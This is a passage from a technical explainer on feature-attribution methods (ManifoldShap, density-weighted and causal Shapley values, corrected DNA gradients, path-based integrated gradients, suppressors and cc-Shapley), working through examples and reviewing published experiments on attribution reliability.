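This avoids learning a conditional distribution for every set of known features. To get ĝ, an analyst can train a classifier to tell real rows from rows with some features altered. Alternatively, the analyst can estimate the data's density and let Z be the densest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the data. Either way, the model's behavior outside Z cannot affect the scores.

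The size of Z matters a great deal. Suppose two features are always equal and spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the model is f = x₁. Take the case (8, 8), and let Z be the band where x₁ and x₂ differ by at most w. Setting x₂ to 8 leaves only rows in which x₁ is at least 8 − w, so the average output can rise above its usual 5 even though the model ignores x₂:

| w | v with only x₂ known | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
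|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The narrowest band gives the conditional scores and the widest gives the marginal ones. All four bands contain every case, so we can't use the data to choose between them. Taufiq and colleagues prove that an unused feature always gets a score of zero if Z is a box (a separate range for each feature) that includes every value of the unused feature. But when features are strongly correlated, a box that contains the data also contains the empty corners that Z was meant to exclude.

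In the first experiment, x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.85 and the model was again f = x₁. Across 500 cases, x₂ never got the larger score under marginal values, but it did in 4% of cases under ManifoldShap and more than 30% under conditional values. Adding 5x₂ to the model's output outside the region that held 99.9% of the data raised the share to more than half under marginal values, but only to about 10% under ManifoldShap. With 100 to 500 features and a similar change to the model, the right feature ranked first in under 10% of cases under marginal values and over 80% under ManifoldShap.

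Another experiment simulated a deliberate deception, using records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The classifier's output depended only on race inside Z and only on invented columns correlated with race outside it. Marginal and conditional values both ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and gave the invented columns attributions of exactly zero.

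This test favored ManifoldShap because Taufiq and colleagues used the same Z to build the deceptive model and to explain it. In practice, an auditor wouldn't know where the model's builder had drawn the boundary of Z. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model inside Z can still alter the scores considerably.

The protection can also give nonzero scores to a feature the model does not use, and this problem grows with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the unused feature's ManifoldShap scores closely resembled its conditional scores. On data scattered closely around a sine curve, the unused feature's scores became more spread out as Z shrank, and they no longer clustered around zero once Z held only 80% of the data.

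Taufiq and colleagues prove that no average over inputs in Z comes closer to the full intervention than theirs. They measure closeness by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The theorem does not single out their average, however. Discarding rows leaves some probability to reassign, and any distribution on Z that nowhere falls below the original probability is equally close, even one that piles all the spare probability onto one small part of Z. ManifoldShap spreads it in proportion to the original probability, which is a natural choice.

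### Weighting by density

Yeh and colleagues avoid a sharp boundary by multiplying the model's output by the density p of the data:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R) × p(x_S, x′_R)

Here x′ is a baseline that supplies the missing features. A mixture that almost never occurs has a density near zero, so even a strange model output there hardly counts. The formula requires one model evaluation for each set of features, plus an estimate of the density. Yeh and colleagues show that it is the only value function that satisfies the conditions they propose.

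Yeh and colleagues want v to be robust in the sense that if |f − g| × p is at most δ everywhere, the value functions of f and g differ by no more than a fixed multiple of δ. Density-weighted values trivially meet this condition, but conditional values do not. This is compatible with the finding by Miroshnikov and colleagues that conditional scores are stable, because Miroshnikov and colleagues average over all cases, whereas Yeh and colleagues consider the worst single case. If a patient's known values are very rare, the conditional average for that patient covers a sparsely populated region, where someone could change the model without noticeably affecting its accuracy.

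This repair explains f × p instead of f, and Taufiq and colleagues show how badly this can distort the scores. Their example has two independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model f = exp(x₁²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so x₁ cancels out of the product. The score of x₁ is therefore zero for every input, although the model uses no other feature. This happens even though the features are independent and no repair was needed. The repair fails even for a model that always outputs 1, because v(S) is then just the density and features get credit for making an input common.

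### Removing the normal part of the gradient

A more direct fix for gradient methods is to keep only the part of the gradient that is tangent to the data manifold and discard the normal part. This requires estimating the manifold for photographs, but for DNA part of the geometry is known exactly.

A network that reads DNA usually receives four numbers for each position in the sequence, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T. The number for the letter present is 1 and the others are 0, which is called one-hot encoding. The four numbers always sum to 1, so they lie in a three-dimensional plane within four-dimensional space. The part of that plane with no negative numbers is a simplex, whose corners are the four letters. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the part of the gradient perpendicular to the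 plane by subtracting the average of the four derivatives at each position:

corrected Gₐ = Gₐ − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T) / 4

If the derivatives at one position are (0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3), their average is 0.6 and the corrected values are (0.3, −0.1, 0.1, −0.3).

The subtracted part does not affect predictions for real sequences. Adding c × (x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1) to the model adds c to all four derivatives but leaves the prediction for every DNA sequence unchanged. A mutation from A to C lowers x_A by 1 and raises x_C by 1, so the gradient's estimate of its effect is G_C − G_A, which is −0.4 both before and after the correction.

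The correction also stays within a single position, so it doesn't move credit between positions the way projection moved credit between income and tax. If the model's output doesn't depend on a position, the four derivatives there are zero before projection and remain zero afterward.

To measure the benefit, Majdandzic and colleagues used 20,000 existing artificial sequences, each 200 letters long, with planted copies of known motifs, which are short patterns that particular proteins bind to. They trained each of four networks 50 times from different random starts and compared the attributions with the planted motifs. The correction consistently brought the scores closer to the motifs on several measures of similarity. This held for the plain gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, which average integrated gradients over many baselines. The researchers describe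 the improvement as substantial. In networks trained on real experimental data, where the correct scores are unknown, the corrected maps usually looked cleaner and rarely looked worse.

They also measured the angle between the gradient and the plane at each position. A calculation from the geometry of four-dimensional space gives the corresponding figures for a random direction:

| Angle to the plane | Share of positions | Random direction |
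|---|---|---|
| More than 30° | 20–40% | 39% |
| More than 45° | 10–20% | 18% |
| More than 60° | 5–15% | 6% |

Majdandzic and colleagues say that the learned function often largely aligns with the simplex. But the networks are not clearly better aligned than a random direction, which also lies mostly in the simplex's plane because the plane spans three of the four dimensions. Larger random starting weights made the off-plane part larger, which fits Melamed and colleagues' explanation, given for simpler networks, that this part is left over from the starting weights.

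The rest of the gradient can still be unreliable after the normal part is removed. Real sequences occupy only the corners of the simplex, so no position in the data is 90% A and 10% C. Adding λ × x_A × x_C to the model doesn't change its prediction for any real sequence, because at least one of x_A and x_C is always zero. But at a position with an A, it raises G_C by λ and leaves G_A unchanged. The estimated effect of mutating A to C can therefore take any value, even after the correction.

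In silico mutagenesis, which replaces a letter in the input and reruns the network, is a safer check. Majdandzic and colleagues note that it needs no correction, since every input it tests is a one-hot sequence. Testing every single-letter mutation of a 200-letter sequence takes 600 extra runs, which is often feasible.

### Paths that follow the data and paths that follow the model

Integrated gradients can use any path γ from a baseline to the input. The score of feature i is then

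Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′(t) is the rate at which the feature changes along the path. The scores sum to the change in output on any path, so the choice of path affects only how they divide it. Researchers have bent the path for two quite different reasons.

Some researchers want the integration path to pass through realistic inputs. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) describes *Manifold Integrated Gradients* as using a generative model to learn the data manifold and then following a geodesic, the shortest curve that stays on the manifold. The resulting attributions depend on the generative model as well as the model being explained. Other researchers use diffusion models, a kind of image generator, to keep the intermediate images close to the training data.

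A realistic path did not determine the scores of income and tax, and it doesn't determine scores on a curved manifold either. Suppose the data lie on the circle x² + y² = 1 and the path follows it from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Adding λ(x² + y² − 1) to the model changes no output on the path. But it changes the score of x by the integral of 2λx as x goes from 1 to 0, which is −λ, and the score of y by +λ. The two scores can therefore be as large as you like in opposite directions, because each partial derivative depends on the model's outputs just off the circle.

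Projecting the gradient onto the tangent direction at every point of the path removes this freedom. The scores still sum to the change in output because the path is tangent. However, a feature the model ignores can now get a nonzero score.

Other researchers bend the path according to the model's own behaviour. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, are concerned with a fault that has little to do with correlation. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel in the photograph never changes along the straight path and gets a score of zero. In a picture of black jets, integrated gradients then largely miss the jets. Salek and Enguehard replace ordinary distance with a measure of how much the output changes. For a model with a single output, the length of a path becomes

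L(γ) = ∫₀¹ | ∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t) | dt

which adds up every rise and fall of the output along the way. Their geodesic makes this total as small as possible.

Nothing keeps such a path near the data. If a model ignores tax, changing the tax figure adds nothing to the path's length, so a shortest path may pass through inputs with an income of 60 and a tax of 1,000. There are also usually many shortest paths, because any path along which the output only rises, or only falls, has the minimum length. The straight path is often one of them.

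Salek and Enguehard also propose a condition called no-cancellation completeness, under which the absolute scores must sum to the absolute change in output. They state that path attributions satisfy it if and only if the path is a geodesic of this kind. This can't hold in general with the usual path formula, as the rain model from the first section shows. On a day with a barometer reading of 1020 and cloud cover of 80%, the model forecasts 35, which is 5 points below the average day. Because the model is linear, the high reading contributes −20 and the clouds +15 along every path, so the absolute scores sum to 35, although the output changes by only 5. The cancellation is accurate here, because the two inputs do push the forecast in opposite directions.

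Martino and Tschiatschek also use the model to guide the path. Their method starts at the image and alters it step by step to bring the predicted probabilities closer to equal across all classes. The path follows the shortest route in the space of probabilities, while limits on step size and a penalty on roughness restrain the changes to the image. In tests on six image classifiers, the method improved most clearly on one measure of attribution quality and was competitive on the others.

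Salek and Enguehard report better results than with integrated gradients when they mask the highest-scoring pixels and record how far the prediction falls. Masked photographs are unusual inputs, so this result is evidence about how the network responds to inputs in general, including unrealistic ones.

### A conflict that no method can escape

The repairs fail in similar ways because no method can satisfy sensitivity, completeness and a third reasonable requirement, "support only", all at once. "Support only" means that the scores depend on the model only through its outputs for inputs that can occur.

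Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. Let f = x₁ and g = x₂, and consider the input (1, 1).

1. The only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and f and g agree on both. A support-only method must therefore give them the same pair of scores, s₁ and s₂.
2. Since f ignores x₂, sensitivity requires s₂ = 0.
3. Since g ignores x₁, sensitivity requires s₁ = 0.
4. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is ½, so completeness requires s₁ + s₂ = ½, which contradicts the previous two steps.

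The same proof works whenever two models agree on all possible inputs, use no feature in common, and predict something other than the baseline. One model might use only income and the other only tax.

ManifoldShap shows which requirement has to go. Let Z contain just the two possible points. (The formal definition requires an open region, so strictly Z is a small disc around each.) With nothing known, v = ½. Setting x₁ to 1 produces the mixtures (1, 0) and (1, 1), and only the second survives, so v = 1. Setting x₂ to 1 produces (0, 1) and (1, 1), and again only the second survives, so v = 1. With both known, v = 1. The score of x₂ under f is therefore

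½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼

and x₁ also gets ¼, exactly as with conditional values. The other methods give the following scores, if the gradient methods treat the two features as moving together continuously between 0 and 1:

| Method | Scores for f = x₁ | Scores for g = x₂ | Requirement it breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley values | ½, 0 | 0, ½ | support only |
| Conditional Shapley values | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | sensitivity |
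| ManifoldShap on the two points | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | sensitivity |
| Density-weighted, baseline (0, 0) | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ | sensitivity and completeness |
| Integrated gradients along x₁ = x₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | support only |
| The same with projected gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | sensitivity |

The last three methods start from (0, 0), so completeness requires their scores to sum to 1 instead of ½.

Earlier papers contain the parts of this argument. Frye and colleagues point out that conditional values must give the same explanation for any two models that agree on the data. Taufiq and colleagues come closer to the full argument. They observe that a model that ignores a feature is indistinguishable inside Z from another that uses it, and argue that a score of zero would then be misleading. They use this to defend ManifoldShap's failures of sensitivity, but don't say that every complete method confined to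 the data must fail in the same way.

Features that are only nearly equal soften the contradiction without removing it. Let x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. A complete and sensitive method has to give x₁ the score x₁ under f and the score 0 under g, a typical difference of 1. But the typical difference between the two models' predictions is only √(2(1 − ρ)). Such a method therefore magnifies differences between models by a factor of at least

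1 / √(2(1 − ρ))

which is about 7 at a correlation of 0.99 and about 71 at 0.9999.

An analyst can satisfy all three requirements at the level of groups by scoring equal features as one group, as Miroshnikov and colleagues propose. The group then gets a score of ½ in both models.

### Causal questions that the repaired scores can answer

Of these repairs, the corrected DNA gradient comes closest to a causal answer. Mutating one letter leaves the others unchanged, so changing the input has the same effect on the prediction as changing the real feature. The difference between two corrected derivatives roughly estimates this effect, and rerunning the network on the mutated sequence measures it directly. Finding out whether the mutation changes what happens in a living cell requires an experiment.

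ManifoldShap approximates the averaged effect of an input on the prediction only when Z is large enough that few rows drop out. A marginal score compares the same rows before and after an edit. If the edit removes rows, part of the difference comes from which rows remain, as when setting x₂ to 1 removed every row in which x₁ was 0.

The formula can also use a causal graph of the real features, and do(X_S = x_S) then describes a change in the world. If higher income causes higher tax, setting someone's income to 60 also sets their tax to 24, and the altered case stays within the data. Z then discards little, and the scores measure the effect of a real feature on the prediction, which is the second causal question. This causal reading comes from the graph, while Z only protects against odd outputs.

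Integrated gradients on a realistic path still add up the inputs' effects on the prediction, including the parts of those effects that the data don't determine. Paths guided by the model do the same, but without keeping the inputs realistic. A projected gradient gives the prediction's response to a joint change in the inputs along the manifold, and its individual scores no longer describe the effect of any one input. That joint response is an answer to the second question only if changing the real feature would move the others in the same way. For example, if income and tax rise together along the line of data, the predicted response is right for a pay rise, which also raises tax, but wrong for a tax increase that leaves income unchanged.

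Density-weighted values, like conditional ones, don't answer any of the three questions, however accurately they are computed. Keeping the inputs realistic also doesn't help answer the third question, which is how a real feature affects the outcome. For example, pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't make it rain, even though every pairing of a low reading with rain in the records is realistic.

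## Causes in the world: suppressors, confounders and causal graphs

To find out whether changing a real feature would change the real outcome, you need to know how the features and the outcome influence one another. A model and its training data generally don't contain this information. A feature can get a large attribution score without even being correlated with the outcome.

### A feature that only cancels noise

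Suppose a barometer's needle drifts with the temperature of the room. A thermometer in the room doesn't by itself help predict rain, but a model can use it to subtract the drift from the barometer reading. The thermometer is a suppressor, because it only cancels noise in another feature.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a small version of this problem, based on examples that Stefan Haufe and others published in 2014. The outcome y is −1 or 1, each half the time, and there are two features:

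x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Only x₁ contains signal, and x₂ is independent of y, but the best linear model still uses x₂.

1. Since x₂ is η₂, the best guess at η₁ given x₂ is (c s₁/s₂)x₂.
2. Subtracting this guess from x₁ leaves y plus some remaining noise, with variance s₁²(1 − c²).
3. The remaining noise is independent of x₂, so x₂ can't reduce it any further.

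The best weights are therefore proportional to (1, −c s₁/s₂). With c = 0.8, s₁² = 0.8 and s₂² = 0.5, if x₁ has weight 1, then x₂ has weight −0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about −1.01. This is slightly larger in magnitude than the weight of x₁, even though x₂ looks useless on its own. The best classifier is right 87% of the time with x₁ alone, 50% with x₂ alone and 97% with both.

Now take the case x = (2, 1), where the output is 2 − 1.01 = 0.99. Four of the methods that Wilming and colleagues analyse, along with the gradient, give these scores:

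| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1.01 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 2 | −1.01 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 2 | −1.01 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1.17 | −0.18 |
| Pattern | 1.29 | 0 |

Pattern, the remedy from 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. It gives x₂ a score of zero because the output no longer varies with x₂ once the noise cancels. Methods that average the output over cases with the same x₂ also give it a score of zero. Conditional Shapley values use the same average when x₂ is added first. But when x₂ is added after x₁, it provides information about how much of x₁ is noise, so it gets some credit.

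Several other popular methods also credit the suppressor, x₂. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the case, roughly reproduces the classifier's weights. The counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change to the inputs that would reverse the decision, lowers x₁ by 0.49 and raises x₂ by 0.49. Permutation importance overstates even how much x₂ helps the classifier. Shuffling x₂ cuts accuracy from 97% to 81%, below the 87% that a classifier reaches without x₂, because a shuffled x₂ adds noise instead of removing it.

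Deleting high-scoring features and checking whether performance falls won't reveal the problem, because deleting x₂ does make the classifier worse. Looking only at the highest scores doesn't help either, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature, as Wilming and colleagues note.

### Whether a suppressor deserves credit

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, consider this credit a serious fault. They propose the *statistical association property*, which a method has if it gives non-zero importance only to features associated with the outcome. They list eleven methods that lack it, including most of those above.

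Their argument rests on what people do with the scores. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model then compares a patient's blood pressure with what is normal for their age. A doctor who sees a high score for age, and knows that age is unrelated to the disease, may reject the model. A researcher who doesn't know this may start looking for an effect of age that doesn't exist. Because the model uses age consistently, the score will be high every time, which may look like confirmation of that effect.

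*Null importance* supports the more permissive view that "relevant" has several meanings, none of them correct for every purpose. In the example with two features, x₂ is irrelevant in the sense that it is independent of y. It is relevant in two other senses, because the model's output depends on it and the best achievable error is higher without it. A developer who removed x₂ because its score was zero would lose ten percentage points of accuracy. Haufe and colleagues themselves accept that developers may want to know which features a model uses, for example to remove the unused ones.

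I think the scores are right about the model and the readers' conclusions are wrong about the world. Another example from Haufe and colleagues makes the difference clear. Let x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is independent of y and influences x₁. The model x₁ + x₂ then predicts y perfectly. The three causal questions have these answers for x₂:

- Raising the number x₂ by 1 and leaving x₁ alone raises the prediction by 1.
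- Raising the real x₂ by 1 also lowers x₁ by 1, so the prediction doesn't change.
- Raising the real x₂ doesn't change the real y.

A gradient of 1 answers only the question about the number. The real feature has no effect on either the prediction or the outcome.

Suppressors also complicate checks for discrimination. Suppose a hiring test gives one group lower scores than another for the same ability, and ability is equally distributed in both groups. A model can use group membership to add the missing points back. Its predictions are then unrelated to group membership, which satisfies demographic parity, a common fairness criterion. But changing the group entry alone would change the prediction, which violates individual fairness as *Null importance* formalises it. An auditor who saw the high attribution score for group membership and had the feature removed would bring the test's bias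 back into the predictions.

The right response to a high score can thus depend on why the feature helps. Haufe and colleagues cite a well-known case in which an image classifier relied on a watermark that happened to accompany one of the classes. It is sensible to make such a model ignore the watermark, since it may fail on new images without one. Ignoring a suppressor usually just makes a model worse, but the score doesn't distinguish a suppressor from a feature like the watermark.

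### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

Confounders cause a different problem, because they create real associations that are not causal effects. An analyst can sometimes remove these associations with an ordinary partial dependence plot. Each point on the plot is the marginal value function when only one feature is known and set to one of its possible values.

Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie, in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2021), point out that this calculation has the same form as Pearl's back-door adjustment:

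E[Y | do(Xᵢ = x)] = E[ E[Y | Xᵢ = x, X_R] ]

The outer average on the right runs over the values of the remaining features X_R in the whole population. If the model's output equals the inner expectation, the right side is exactly the partial dependence plot. The left side equals the right side if X_R satisfies the back-door criterion, which has two parts:

- No feature in X_R is an effect of Xᵢ.
- The features in X_R block every path between Xᵢ and Y that starts with an arrow into Xᵢ. In the simplest case, this means that they include every common cause of the two.

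So the plot shows a causal effect if the other features are the right ones to adjust for and the model is accurate, including at the combinations of feature values that the plot creates. Accuracy at those combinations requires enough overlap in the data.

In the earlier model of illness and treatment, severity adds 0.40 to the risk of death and intensive treatment subtracts 0.05, but severely ill patients usually get the intensive treatment. We assume that the model gives the true risks in a hospital and that no other variable influences both treatment and death. Among patients on intensive treatment, 41% die, compared with 14% of the others, so treatment looks dangerous. But the partial dependence plot for treatment falls from 0.30 to 0.25. This drop of 0.05 is the true effect, because severity satisfies the back-door criterion for treatment.

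The plot for severity rises by 0.40, from 0.075 to 0.475, but severity's full effect is a rise of 0.36. The criterion fails because severity affects treatment. When a patient becomes severely ill, doctors usually treat them more intensively, and their risk rises from 0.095 to 0.455. So only one of the model's two plots shows the full effect of its feature, although both are the same kind of plot.

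Causal Dependence Plots, a method by Joshua Loftus, Lucius Bynum and Sakina Hansen, deal with this case by using a causal model of the features alongside the predictive model. When the analyst changes one feature, the features it influences change too. For severity, one plot would show the total effect, a rise of 0.36. Two other versions would show the direct effect, +0.40, and the effect through treatment, −0.04.

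These plots show the effect of a real feature on the prediction. In the hospital, that is also its effect on the risk of death, because the model gives the true risk and its inputs are the direct causes.

No causal graph is needed if the feature is randomised. *Null importance* proves that a randomised feature has no association with the outcome exactly when it has no effect on the outcome's distribution, as long as every value of interest can occur. This result covers the association between the feature and the outcome when no other inputs are considered. Attributions from a model with more inputs may still not be causal, because those inputs may be effects of the randomised feature or of the outcome.

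### Shapley values that use a causal graph

A causal graph can also change how Shapley values divide credit among features. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020) proposed *asymmetric Shapley values*, which use the conditional value function but average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. Heskes and colleagues (2020) proposed *causal Shapley values*, which normally average over every order but set the known features by intervention.

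A small example shows how much the graph matters. Let the model be f = x₂. X₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and X₂ is distributed like X₁ plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, so the expected value of X₂ given X₁ is X₁. The case to explain is x = (1, 1.5).

Suppose first that X₁ causes X₂. Setting X₁ to 1 raises the expected value of X₂ to 1, so the value function is:

- v(∅) = 0
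- v({1}) = 1
- v({2}) = 1.5
- v({1, 2}) = 1.5

x₁ adds 1 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, because x₂ is then already fixed. Its causal Shapley value is the average, 0.5, and x₂ gets the remaining 1.0. Asymmetric Shapley values use only the order in which x₁ comes first, so x₁ gets 1.0 and x₂ gets 0.5.

If X₂ causes X₁ instead, setting X₁ does nothing to X₂, and v({1}) is 0. The scores of x₁ and x₂ are then 0 and 1.5 by either method. A third possibility is that a hidden common cause produces the whole correlation:

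| How the correlation arises | Causal values (x₁, x₂) | Asymmetric values (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ causes X₂ | 0.5, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.5 |
| X₂ causes X₁ | 0, 1.5 | 0, 1.5 |
| Hidden common cause | 0, 1.5 | 0.5, 1.0 |

In the last row, neither feature causes the other, so asymmetric values allow both orders and reduce to conditional Shapley values. They credit x₁, although changing the real X₁ would not affect the prediction. All three graphs can produce the same Gaussian data, so no amount of such data can show which row applies.

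Even with the right graph, the scores may not be the effects a reader wants. If X₁ causes X₂, raising the real X₁ from 0 to 1 raises the expected prediction by 1. The causal Shapley value of x₁ is only half that, because in half the orders X₂ is already fixed when x₁ is added. An applicant who wants to know what a change would do needs the effect itself, which can be computed from the same graph and model.

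Do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, use the real outcome instead of the prediction. If the outcome in the example is X₂ plus independent noise, the do-Shapley values equal the causal Shapley values. If both features are only consequences of the outcome, all do-Shapley values are zero, but causal Shapley values can still be large because the features cause the prediction.

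### Credit for single arrows

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAG-SHAP, a method that uses the arrows of the graph as the players in the Shapley calculation. An intervention on an arrow fixes only the value that passes along it. For example, the arrow from X₁ to X₂ can carry the value 1 while the arrow from X₁ to the model still carries a random value from the population. DAG-SHAP averages over orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing arrows.

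For f = x₂, with X₁ causing X₂, the arrow from X₁ to X₂ adds 1, the arrow from X₂ to the model adds the remaining 0.5, and the arrow from X₁ to the model adds nothing. The scores are therefore 1.0 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, the same as the asymmetric values.

The two methods differ when features interact. Sun and colleagues object that under asymmetric values a cause always joins before its effects, so it never gets credit for working together with them. Take f = x₁ × x₂ with the same data and the same case. The output is 1.5 and the average output is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide:

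| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0 | 0.50 |
| DAG-SHAP | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.75 | −0.25 |

All three methods use the correct graph and the same model, yet their scores for x₂ differ even in sign. A causal graph determines what happens when someone changes a feature, but not how to divide a joint effect among features.

Sun and colleagues give an example of the same point, though they use it to argue that attribution is a separate task from estimating effects. A person's body mass index is 5 units above a baseline and they sleep 2 hours less. On average, each extra unit raises the risk of a heart attack by 1 percentage point and each lost hour raises it by 2. These effects add up to 9 points, but the model's prediction rises by 11 because the two features interact. An attribution might assign 6.5 points to body mass index and 4.5 to sleep.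 Losing the weight would not necessarily lower the prediction by 6.5 points, because the shares also depend on the rule for dividing the interaction.

In their experiments, DAG-SHAP had the smallest error on a synthetic dataset and two real ones. With a neural network on the synthetic data, its average error was 6.84, compared with 19.80 for marginal, 31.02 for conditional, 58.75 for causal and 78.92 for asymmetric values. On US census data, the errors were 0.12 for DAG-SHAP and 0.21 for causal values, the next best.

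However, the benchmark strongly favours DAG-SHAP. To get the "correct" scores, Sun and colleagues split each feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, computed asymmetric causal Shapley values for the copies and added them up. DAG-SHAP is designed to do almost the same thing. The experiments show that DAG-SHAP can estimate this quantity accurately, but not that people should prefer this quantity to the others.

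### Breakfast and blood glucose

Jörg Martin and Stefan Haufe use a graph for a narrower purpose in *cc-Shapley*, namely to stop suppressors from getting credit. In their main example, a doctor tests a patient for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise, and U is noise with standard deviation 10. The average of C is 60, with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of patients have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but both raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider.

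For a patient with a glucose level of 125, the probability of diabetes is 96% if C was 20 but only 3% if C was 60, because breakfast then explains much of the reading. A high intake therefore lowers the predicted risk, and its ordinary Shapley values are negative. A reader might wrongly conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

The ordinary values in this comparison are conditional Shapley values for an ideal model. They add up terms of the form

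E[Y | Xⱼ, S] − E[Y | S]

where S contains the features that joined before Xⱼ. cc-Shapley values, short for "causal context", replace them with

E[Y | Xⱼ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

and average over the orders as usual. The calculation sets the earlier features by intervention but only observes the feature that joins. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 125, the reading is no longer evidence of diabetes, and there is nothing for breakfast to explain away.

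For the patient with C = 20 and a glucose level of 125, the changes in the probability of diabetes, in percentage points, are:

| Feature and method | Joins first | Joins second | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, either method | −8 | +81 | +36 |
| Breakfast, ordinary Shapley | 0 | +88 | +44 |
| Breakfast, cc-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary values give the light breakfast more credit than the glucose. Under cc-Shapley, the information about breakfast still raises the credit for glucose, because a reading of 125 is more alarming after a light meal, but breakfast receives zero credit. The cc-Shapley values do not satisfy completeness, since they sum to only 36 while the prediction is 81 points above the average.

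Among the other graph-based methods, do-Shapley values are zero for both features, since neither causes diabetes, while causal Shapley values give breakfast a negative score when the intake is high. This score correctly describes how the prediction changes when someone fixes the glucose level and changes the intake, although Martin and Haufe call it false. It is misleading about breakfast as people eat it, because a bigger breakfast raises glucose by 0.4 for each unit, the model subtracts the same amount, and the expected prediction stays at 15%.

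Martin and Haufe tested cc-Shapley's central idea on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They compared one feature's coefficient on its own with its coefficient after adding a second feature. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it often changed the coefficient a lot, but setting it by intervention left the coefficient almost unchanged.

In a second simulation, a high body mass index raised the risk of diabetes, and both raised two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, while cc-Shapley values made it look harmful. A third experiment used measurements of eight proteins and a published causal graph. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive, matching the simple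 association. Martin and Haufe did not check whether changing PKC would change the target.

cc-Shapley values do not measure causal effects, because they only observe the feature that joins. Glucose gets 36 points although it does not cause diabetes in this graph. Confounded features also get credit. Recall the barometer, where rain follows 40% of all days but 64% of days on which the needle points to "low". With air pressure as the other feature, the needle adds 24 points when it joins first and nothing when someone has already set the pressure. Its cc-Shapley value is 12 points, though pushing the needle has no effect on the rain. The method removes false associations that arise from colliders and leaves the other non-causal ones in place.

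### Why not score one feature at a time?

A simpler way to avoid colliders is to measure each feature's association with the outcome separately. In the breakfast example, this gives carbohydrates a score of zero and doesn't require a causal graph. The Pattern method uses the same idea.

Separate scores can miss features that matter only in combination. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X₁ × X₂. The expected value of Y is zero given either feature alone, so both separate scores are zero, even though the two features together determine Y and changing either one reverses its sign. The cc-Shapley value of each feature is ½X₁X₂, half of the outcome.

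*cc-Shapley* makes this argument with features that are 0 or 1, but the separate scores aren't zero then, because the expected value of Y rises from ¼ to ½ if X₁ = 1. The argument works with features that are −1 or 1.

The example also exposes a weakness in the statistical association property. X₁ is a cause of Y but is independent of it, so a method with that property must give X₁ no importance. Martin and Haufe avoid this conclusion by proving instead that a feature's cc-Shapley value is zero if the graph implies that the feature is independent of the outcome. Here the graph doesn't imply independence, because it contains an arrow from X₁ to Y. The two conditions coincide only if the graph is "faithful", meaning that every independence in the data follows from the graph.

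### Wrong arrows and hidden common causes

All of these methods take the causal graph as given. If an analyst draws an arrow backwards, the attributions will be correct for that graph but not for the real world, as when x₁'s causal Shapley value was 0.5 instead of 0. The analyst can't detect this mistake from the model's accuracy.

Software can sometimes infer the direction of the arrows from data. In their experiment with 3,000 linear systems, Martin and Haufe used DirectLiNGAM, an algorithm that assumes linear effects and non-Gaussian noise. Their simulations met both assumptions and had no hidden common causes. Real data may not meet these three conditions, and Martin and Haufe say that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge.

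A hidden common cause can be worse than a reversed arrow. Suppose the hospital never recorded severity. A model with treatment as its only input would correctly predict a risk of 0.41 for patients on intensive treatment and 0.14 for the others. An analyst whose graph had only an arrow from treatment to death would calculate a do-Shapley value of 0.41 − 0.275 = +0.135 for a patient on intensive treatment. The true value is 0.25 − 0.275 = −0.025. The analyst's value has the wrong sign, and collecting more records of the same kind would only increase the analyst's confidence in it.

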